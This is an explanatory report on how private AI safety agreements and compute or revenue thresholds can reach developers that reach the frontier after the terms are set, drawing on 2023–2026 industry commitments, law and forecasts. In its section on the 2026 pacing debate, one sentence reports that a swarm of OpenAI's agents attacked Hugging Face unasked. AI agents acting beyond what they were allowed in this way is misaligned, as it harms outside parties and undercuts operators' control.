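# How private AI safety agreements can cover new entrants

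## What a private AI safety agreement is, and whom it can bind

A private AI safety agreement is a set of safety rules that AI companies adopt without being legally required to. Some agreements cover testing or outside inspection. A pacing agreement limits how fast the companies raise the capabilities of their models. The companies that accept the terms are the signatories. Most proposals concern frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest capability of the day, and membership of that group changes. A newcomer is a company that reaches the frontier after the signatories have settled their terms, and it has not agreed to those terms.

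Suppose three frontier developers agree in January 2027 that each will wait 60 days after training a new model before using it in research on the next one. (Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.) They do not invite a fourth company because it is too small at the time. In January 2028 that company finishes a model as capable as the ones the three had in mind, and starts using it the same day to develop a successor. It has not broken the agreement, because it never joined. The signatories can keep waiting while the newcomer catches up, or they can drop the limit. Either way, not every frontier model gets the 60 days of study that they set out to secure.

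A year is a realistic interval. An estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* places Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not closely follow the leaders' work. The newcomer's speed therefore depends partly on the signatories, since companies that delay their releases leave imitators less to learn from. According to the same analysis, limits on inputs or research methods, like the one in the example, would remove much of the leaders' advantage, though probably not all of it. Many people inside the companies expect worse. The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) reports that Joe Benton, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic in September, described colleagues who fear that if they stop, "other, less conscientious people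 take their place".

### Pledges, contracts and membership rules

Companies commit themselves privately in several legal forms, and the forms differ mainly in who can hold a company to its word.

A public pledge is the weakest form of agreement. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Two such announcements do not make a contract, so OpenAI would have no claim against Anthropic if Anthropic ended the evaluators' access. Staff, customers and journalists could make the reversal embarrassing, and a regulator might act against a company that misled consumers about its practices. Il Foglio's commentary *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026)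 finds this pledge credible because evaluators cost money, compromise confidentiality and limit managers' freedom. Accepting those burdens is good evidence that a company means its promise today, but weaker evidence that it will keep the promise in two years, when doing so may be harder.

A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce, usually by awarding damages and sometimes by ordering a party to perform. A pledge can become a contract. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Accenture and Anthropic can presumably enforce those terms against each other, but rival developers and the public ordinarily cannot. A contract among developers would let each enforce the terms against the others. It would also raise competition law issues, which a company that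 pauses on its own has little reason to fear, as an article in Lawfare explains.

Membership rules work much like contracts. An industry body adopts bylaws, and a company accepts them when it joins. The body can then investigate, suspend or expel a member. Since a member can normally resign, the rules constrain it about as much as it values membership.

The same safety rule can take more than one of these forms. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, whose scheme Lawfare describes, propose that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes after the developers have dealt with the danger and met defined safety thresholds. In the loosest version, each company decides whether to pause, under public pressure. In firmer versions, the companies agree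 to pause. Even the firmest private version covers only the developers that take part, so a newcomer outside the scheme does not have to pause, and nobody has to notify it when a model fails.

People disagree about how much private agreements can achieve without government enforcement. Amodei compares outside evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside banks. David Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection applies most strongly to pledges, since courts can enforce contracts. But the prospect of paying damages after a long lawsuit is a milder threat than a regulator's power to penalise a bank directly.

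### The consent rule

Even a legally enforceable agreement binds only those who consent to it, a principle common-law lawyers call privity of contract. The US Supreme Court applied it in 2002 in *EEOC v. Waffle House*. An employee of the restaurant chain had agreed to arbitrate disputes, but the Court held that this did not stop the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency that had not signed the agreement, from suing over his dismissal.

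The same rule applies to states. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs how treaties work, provides that a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state unless that state consents. Under the articles that follow, an outside state is bound by an obligation only if it accepts it expressly and in writing, but the law presumes its assent to a right. Similarly, contract law in many countries lets two parties give a third a benefit that it can enforce, but does not let them impose a debt on it. Signatories to an AI safety agreement could therefore offer a newcomer benefits such as access to shared safety research without asking it first, but they could not impose a waiting period on it in the same way.

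This limits what a scope clause can do. The clause sets out which companies or models an agreement covers, and its drafters can word it as broadly as they like. But a clause covering "every developer that trains a model above a stated size" places no duty on the fourth company in the example, even though the company fits that description. The clause can still determine which of the signatories' own models fall under the rules, set out who is eligible to join later, and define an event that changes the signatories' duties to one another.

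A statute can bind companies without their consent if they meet its definition and fall within its territory. A state can also extend a private agreement to companies that never consented to it. In Germany, for example, the labour ministry can declare a collective agreement between a union and an employers' association generally binding. The declaration extends the agreement to employers in the sector that never joined the association, even if the wording stays the same.

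Treaty law has one partial exception to the principle that agreements bind only their parties. A treaty rule may come to bind outside states once it has become customary international law. The nearest equivalent for companies is in negligence law. Courts often treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires, so a newcomer that skipped a precaution taken by all its rivals might be harder to defend after an accident. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei writes that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with a new AI law. But courts treat industry practice only as evidence, and generally consider it only after something has gone wrong.

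### Three routes to automatic coverage

Automatic coverage means that an agreement's terms apply to a newcomer without a new negotiation. Drafters can achieve this in three ways that respect the consent rule.

The simplest way to bind new entrants is to get their consent early or give them a standing way to join. A young developer can sign while its models are far below the agreement's limit, with its duties beginning the day it crosses that limit. A company that does not yet exist cannot sign, but the founders can write an accession procedure that lets later companies join on the existing terms. Either way, the newcomer takes on duties that the others can enforce. Both methods depend on a willing newcomer, however, and the company that stands to gain most from moving faster than the signatories has the least reason to sign.

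Signatories can also write their own duties so that they change when an outsider crosses a set threshold. In the example, the three developers could have agreed that the waiting period shrinks from 60 days to 14 once an outsider has a model of equal capability. They could have included a reopener, a clause that obliges them to renegotiate or relax terms when such an event occurs, or a minimum participation clause, under which the limit applies only while enough of the industry has joined. The newcomer's consent is not needed, because the only duties that change are those of companies that agreed to the change. This covers the newcomer only in a loose sense, since the agreement accounts for it automatically but leaves it as free as before. Such clauses make signing less risky and reduce the advantage of staying out. However, a limit that loosens when an outsider catches up gives the least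 protection when the most companies have the dangerous capability. The signatories must also find out that an outsider has crossed the threshold, which is difficult if the outsider keeps its best model for internal use.

A private agreement can reach unwilling newcomers through a gatekeeper, a company that supplies the chips, data centres or cloud services they need. The gatekeeper can make safety terms a condition of sale. It may do so because it has signed the agreement itself, or because one of its own suppliers required it through a flow-down clause, a contract term that obliges a party to pass the same rule on to its customers or suppliers. The newcomer still consents by signing the supply contract, though it signs because it needs the goods. This method requires the gatekeeper's cooperation and fails if the newcomer can buy elsewhere. Governments can also restrict these supplies without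 the supplier's consent. Amodei has called on Washington to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a report in Greek.

### The 2026 debate over voluntary pacing

These questions became pressing in the second half of 2026, when people at the leading developers began to call publicly for a slower pace. In July, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement. Its website lists 1,171 signers, though Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 a day after its release. He also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The signers warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting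 systems, and that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier. The statement sets no limit and creates no duty for any company. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

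In September, Amodei, who also signed, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier company, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic took the evaluator step alone. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that developers could coordinate through checkpoints, so that a model with a given dangerous capability must pass certain safety certifications before its developer goes further. It adds that companies could limit computing power, the structure of training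 runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei concedes that some of this would need government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

He does not expect voluntary coordination to reach everyone. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes to attack, he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A statute does not require consent, so it would cover the fourth company in the example on the day it met the definition, provided that it fell under US law. Foreign developers are one reason he adds the step between governments. Because laws take time and AI moves quickly, he writes in a passage quoted by The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies should work together on standards in the meantime, with embedded evaluators to check that they keep to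 them. Altman went further and said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

The preference for rules that bind everyone had appeared in January in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei called voluntary action by companies a "no-brainer" but insisted that some government action would also be necessary. He also cautioned that government measures can coerce unwilling actors who doubt the risks, and that some of those doubters may be right. This concern applies directly to newcomers.

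In November he turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general principle of pacing. He also defends what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice spreads because recruits and customers start to ask its rivals for the same. This influence could reach a newcomer that has signed no agreement, but it cannot oblige the newcomer to do anything. Amodei acknowledges that it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. He welcomed voluntary initiatives such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence but argued, in InfoCom's account, that a single company backing out of its commitments is enough to endanger the public. A company that never made commitments poses at least the same problem.

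Anthropic's conduct suggests how far a developer will go alone. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors, while InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a voluntary 14-day wait. Fear of competitors who do not wait could explain the shorter period, though a company might also start with a short trial for practical reasons. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

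It is uncertain whether a law will arrive in time. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled, and that the prospects may change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. The American Conservative objects that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle", since only rich, established developers could afford to comply. This objection applies more strongly to private terms that incumbents impose through a supplier, because a newcomer can at least lobby a legislature before it votes.

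## Agreements that list their members by name

The simplest scope clause is a list of the companies that have signed. Anyone can easily check whether a company is on it, without measuring a model or estimating how much computing power was used to build it. Every listed company has accepted the terms, so the agreement satisfies the consent rule. Founders can also agree on a list quickly, because they need to persuade only the companies in the negotiations and can postpone deciding what makes a company a frontier developer.

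Naming members becomes a weakness over time, because the list includes only the companies that mattered and were willing to join on the day they signed. A new company isn't on the list until it signs too.

### The lists of 2023, 2024 and 2026

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to test their systems before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing. O'Brien and Miller reported that no one specified who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. Eight more companies joined in September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

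The 2023 text's model-specific commitments also applied only to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. If that threshold is fixed, nearly every leading model since then has passed it, and more models meet the description each year, even though the list of companies has not changed since Apple joined.

The second list came out of a summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This group was more international than the first. Alongside the large American developers, it included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models, to name the level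 of risk they would consider intolerable, and to explain how they would stay below it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the policies that companies have written to manage these risks.

Four more companies (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. The signatories had promised to publish their policies by the next summit, in February 2025. By March, 12 of the 20 had done so, which suggests that fewer companies are carrying out the terms than have signed.

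The most recent of these agreements, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has the shortest list of members. President Trump, whose preferred term for AI is "super intelligence", signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole arrangement. They will also meet regularly to set standards.

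The companies reached this agreement in about a week. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch the following Tuesday. The agreement was one page long and had no penalties or timeline.

### "Every company" and the six that signed

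The Accord commits only the six signatory companies, although it describes measures for every frontier developer. According to the passage in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, building public trust starts with "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" having robust internal controls. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that this does not limit the measures to the signatories. But the sentence only expresses the signatories' view of what other companies ought to do. Their promise comes later and covers only themselves: "each of our companies are committed to doing this", in the text quoted by IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

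Amazon and Microsoft arguably fit the broader description, since both train and sell large AI models. Neither signed, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were at the lunch. Executives of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese or European developer signed. The phrase "training and deploying" also leaves a gap, because a newcomer could train a frontier model, keep it for internal research and argue that it had not deployed anything.

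Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "an accord that the whole industry could come to". By mid-November 2026 no seventh company had publicly joined. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and leader of Trump's AI task force, said at a White House meeting that month that more companies might join. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report, relays this from Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed official describing the closed meeting. The official gave no names, dates or procedure for joining.

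Outsiders have a legal reason to hesitate before joining, because a company that has made no commitments cannot break them. Arnold & Porter warns that a signatory that departs from its public commitments could face claims for unfair or deceptive practices. A company with publicly traded shares could also face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission if the departure made its statements materially misleading. The firm still expects some indirect effects on outsiders, since customers may copy the Accord's measures into their purchasing contracts and insurers may start to treat them as normal practice.

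### The 2023 list against the frontier of late 2026

Three years is long enough to see whether a list still covers the leading developers. In late 2026 the leading American model developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which all signed the Accord. Nvidia, the sixth signatory, is important mainly because it sells chips to the others. The leading Chinese developers, which trail the Americans by some months, include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. The table shows which of these nine developers signed each list, and adds Amazon and Microsoft.

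| Developer | White House commitments (2023) | Seoul commitments (2024) | White House Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhipu | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | No | No | No |

The 2023 list omits xAI, one of the five American leaders, and all four Chinese developers, so five of the nine are missing. Three of the five were new companies. Elon Musk announced xAI on 12 July 2023, nine days before the first seven companies made their commitments, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were also founded that year. Alibaba and Zhipu were already building models, so their absence has more to do with geography, since the White House had gathered an almost entirely American group.

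Conversely, 12 of the 16 companies on the 2023 list are not among the leaders in late 2026, and most of them never were. For example, Adobe, IBM, Salesforce and Palantir mainly sell software to businesses, while Amazon and Microsoft train their own models but also sell access to those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Inflection is the clearest case of a company that dropped back. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion, partly to build one of the largest AI computing clusters in the world. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to business customers. It still signed the Seoul commitments two months later.

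The list has therefore held up fairly well for the leading American companies, missing one of the five after three years. That may be enough for an agreement to share safety research. It is much less reassuring for a pacing agreement, because a single fast outsider can put every signatory under pressure to drop the limit.

xAI signed two later lists of safety commitments with different terms instead of joining the 2023 one. Writing a new agreement lets the founders update the rules and invite companies that have become important, but it also gives existing members a chance to leave. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, signed in 2023 and 2024 but stayed out of the Accord.

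### Successor, affiliate and acquisition clauses

A list can also become outdated when the companies on it merge or reorganize. xAI merged with the social network X in 2025 and became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026, so Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that Musk signed the Accord for SpaceXAI, while Hindustan Times reports that he signed for xAI. The two reports also differ on whether Sundar Pichai signed for Google or for its parent company, Alphabet. These differences matter little while the Accord is voluntary, but in a contract they could determine who has to comply. If only a subsidiary had signed, the parent could train its next model in a different subsidiary.

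A change of leadership can matter too. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia, and less than seven weeks later VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) referred to him as its former chief executive. A contract would still have bound Nvidia after he left. The pledge he signed, which Trump called "morally binding," depends more on whether the next chief executive agrees with it.

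Drafters can deal with most changes of ownership in advance. Under an affiliate clause, a signatory promises that every company it controls will follow the rules. Contracts often define control as ownership of more than half of the voting shares, but AI companies also make large deals for smaller stakes. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a supplier of training data that had signed the 2023 commitments, and hired Scale's chief executive. Under a majority test, Scale would not count as Meta's affiliate. A signatory that took a similar stake in a young developer could gain a close partner that was free to ignore the agreement. A lower ownership threshold would cover more of these deals, as would a test based on who directs the training and use of the models.

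A successor clause covers a signatory that sells its AI business. In a full merger, the surviving company normally inherits the other's contracts, but a company that buys only assets can usually acquire the computers and models without taking on the contract. The clause therefore requires the signatory to sell only to a buyer that accepts the agreement. The other signatories can sue for damages if it sells to anyone else, and they may be able to persuade a court to stop such a sale beforehand.

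But a successor clause applies only when a company is sold. Microsoft hired Inflection's staff and licensed its models without buying the company. No safety promise was lost, because Microsoft had made the same commitments in 2023, but a company that hadn't made them could have struck the same deal. To cover such deals, the clause would have to mention model licences and the hiring of whole teams as well as sales.

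An acquisition clause extends the agreement to any developer that a signatory buys, perhaps after a few months to adjust. If one of the three developers with the 60-day waiting period bought the fourth company in 2028, the fourth company's next model would be subject to the wait. Such a clause can bring in a true newcomer, but only if the newcomer sells itself to a signatory.

### After-acquired stores and former staff

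American unions have long used after-acquired store clauses, in which a supermarket chain, for example, agrees that its union contract will also apply to stores it later opens or buys in the same area. In 1975 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees union elections, decided a dispute over such clauses at the supermarket chain Kroger. Unions had asked Kroger to recognise them at its new stores because a majority of the employees had signed cards in their favour, but Kroger insisted on an election. The Board held that Kroger had given up its right to demand one by agreeing to the clauses, provided that the unions could show majority support.

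The decision is a precedent for automatic coverage, since a contract came to apply to stores that did not exist when the parties signed it. This was possible because the new stores belonged to an employer that had already consented. The employees in those stores had not consented, and the unions still had to win the support of a majority of them. A competitor that opened a supermarket nearby had no obligations to the unions under Kroger's contract, even if it took Kroger's customers.

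Hiring a signatory's workers also does not bind a company to the signatory's contracts. In *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), the security firm Burns had taken over guarding a Lockheed plant from Wackenhut, and 27 of its 42 guards there had worked for Wackenhut. The US Supreme Court ruled that Burns had to bargain with the guards' union but did not have to honour the contract Wackenhut had signed. The duty to bargain came from a federal labour statute, and no comparable law would make a new AI developer negotiate with the signatories of a safety agreement because it had hired their researchers.

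A lab founded by a signatory's former staff is therefore a new party, and AI companies often begin this way. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in 2025. OpenAI made its White House commitments before Sutskever and Murati left, but those commitments did not extend to their new companies. A successor or affiliate clause would not have changed that, because neither founder bought a business from OpenAI and OpenAI does not control either company.

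Signatories could ask their employees to promise that any lab they start will join the agreement. However, California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most contracts that restrain people from working for or starting a competitor, and a court might treat this promise as one. Even if the promise were valid, it would bind only the founder, and the new company would still have to sign the agreement itself.

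## Compute and company-size thresholds

An agreement's founders cannot list a company that does not exist yet, but they can describe it. The most common description uses compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A developer plans its compute before it starts a training run, so a compute threshold can apply before there is a finished model to test. Like any other scope clause, a compute threshold does not bind a newcomer that has not signed.

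### How to count training compute

Compute thresholds are measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are the single additions and multiplications that computers do in training. Legislators usually set the threshold at 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) or 10²⁶ FLOP. FLOP measures the total amount of work and is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the unit in US bills as operations per second. A contract with that error would limit how fast a computer may run instead of how much training a model may receive.

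Anyone who knows four numbers can work out the total:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × training time in seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

A newcomer might have 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 35% utilisation, the cluster would perform 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second. It would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days, and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 331 days. With 100,000 chips, the newcomer would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days.

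A newcomer renting chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would pay about $16 million for 10²⁵ FLOP and about $160 million for 10²⁶. Many start-ups can raise $16 million, but far fewer can raise $160 million.

Outsiders can use the same formula to estimate a rival's training run, but they have to guess some inputs, such as utilisation. At 50% utilisation, the newcomer would cross 10²⁵ after 23 days. An error of that size matters little when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether all the chips were working on one model. A company that splits its cluster among five projects may never cross the threshold with any of them.

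### Fixed and relative lines

A fixed compute threshold that covers only the leading companies when an agreement is founded soon covers the companies behind them too, unless someone amends it. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or about tenfold every year and a half. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, and recent American state laws use 10²⁶.

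A relative threshold rises as the largest training runs grow. For example, the agreement's founders might cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of compute threshold would cover. They assumed that the total compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4) and the historical trend (6.3). They also assumed that 40% of this compute goes to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023 in a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The table gives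 the median results of 1,000 runs with varied assumptions.

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, all to date | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, all to date | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP, all to date | 0 | 2 | 10 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest, new that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

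The fixed-line rows count every model released so far, while the last row counts only one year's releases, so the table exaggerates the contrast. The number of new models above 10²⁶ each year still roughly doubles, from about 17 in 2026 to about 34 in 2028, and the number near the frontier stays at about 15.

The ranges are wide mostly because nobody knows what share of the world's training compute the largest run will use, and the forecast allows anything from 5% to 50%. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within the 90% ranges. This is a fairly weak test because they had built the method from data for those same years. They point out that the database includes only notable models, so their medians are probably too low, especially for models far behind the leaders. But they count models rather than companies, and a large developer may release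 several models a year, so an agreement with a threshold at 10²⁶ would involve many fewer than 81 companies in 2028.

The fixed and relative compute thresholds are currently about the same. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, and a tenth of that is 10²⁶, the fixed threshold in the state laws. If the largest run reaches 10²⁸ FLOP, the relative threshold will rise to 10²⁷, and a newcomer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP will be above the fixed threshold but below the relative one.

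Whether the agreement should cover that newcomer depends on its purpose. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a competitor trains a larger one, so a fixed threshold suits an agreement on testing for such dangers. A pacing agreement is more about companies that could overtake the signatories, which depends on their distance from the frontier. Kumar and Manning likewise say that the choice of threshold depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from closeness to the largest models.

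Thresholds set relative to the largest training run are harder to administer, because someone has to know the size of that run. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that uses the largest model at the start of a three-month period as the reference for the whole period. Signatories could ask an auditor to do the same with their confidential figures, but the auditor might not learn about runs by companies that have not signed. A relative threshold also rises whenever a leading company trains a larger model, so companies that were just above it are released from their duties even though their own models have not changed.

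### Capable models below the line

Both kinds of threshold rest on the assumption that more capable models take more compute to train, which is only roughly true. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, which Epoch AI estimates took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it had built on V3 and which came close to the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold. An agreement with the same threshold as the EU's would have missed DeepSeek.

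Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one, makes such cases more likely. The smaller model picks up much of the ability for a fraction of the compute, and the threshold counts only the compute used to train the smaller model. New York's legislature tried to deal with this in the AI bill it passed in June 2025, which treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Signatories could copy that clause, but they would have to know when a newcomer had distilled one of their models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for US legislation, recommends channels through which large developers can report suspected distillation to the government and to each other.

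A threshold can also miss compute used after the initial training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then often improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems correctly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, because it had concentrated on reinforcement learning with a smaller starting model. GPT-5 was the more capable model, so a threshold between the two totals would have covered only the weaker one. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, since OpenAI would eventually scale up both stages. A scope clause can at least count both stages, as California's law does by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total.

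The compute a developer spends running its model is hard to include in a training-compute threshold. A developer can get better answers by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies on the same problem, and neither adds to the training total. This is a large omission for a pacing agreement, whose most important targets may be companies that use their models to do AI research. Kumar and Manning assumed that 60% of AI compute in 2026 would go to experiments, serving customers and other purposes besides training models for release.

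Newcomers can also start from another company's model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone can download these and continue the training. Suppose the newcomer with 10,000 chips takes an open model that needed 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and trains it for another 165 days, adding 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the agreement counts only the newcomer's own compute, the newcomer is below a 10²⁶ threshold. If the agreement also counts the original training, the newcomer is above the threshold, but so is a small firm that adjusts the same model in an afternoon. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if it used more than about a third of the original training compute. The newcomer added 42%, so it would be a provider, and the small firm would not.

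Finally, leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use for training. OpenAI withheld the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, and even the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 rests on Epoch's estimates. Signatories can open their own records to an evaluator but cannot inspect an outsider's, although the outsider's cloud provider may know how many chips it rents. The timing of coverage also matters. The FRONTIER Act, a bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained a frontier model or has started to. Under that wording, an early signatory's duties would begin when it started its first large training run, while it could still prepare for them.

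### Revenue and spending triggers

An agreement can set its threshold by the size of the company instead of the compute used to train a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that compute is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, and that legislators who rely on it will have to keep revising their definitions. They add that many of the risks come from a developer's conduct as a whole, including how well it guards its research secrets and what it does with models it never releases. They suggest covering companies that spend a very large amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year. Companies of that size can afford to comply, and smaller ones would be exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan were writing about regulation, but their argument carries over well to private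 agreements, because companies make the promises.

American lawmakers tend to combine a compute threshold with a company-size threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, to every developer that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It reserves heavier duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act originally set its size threshold at $100 million of spending on compute for frontier models, but later amendments brought the threshold close to California's. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the other two laws as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

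According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft called the Great American AI Act largely shares the state definitions but applies a revenue test even to the basic category of frontier developer. This difference matters for newcomers, because a company with little revenue that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP would have some duties in California but would not be a frontier developer at all under the federal draft.

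| Text | Compute line | Size test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only |
| New York bill as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with a separate rule for distilled models | More than $100 million spent on compute for frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ FLOP | Revenue above $500 million |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10²⁵ FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year |

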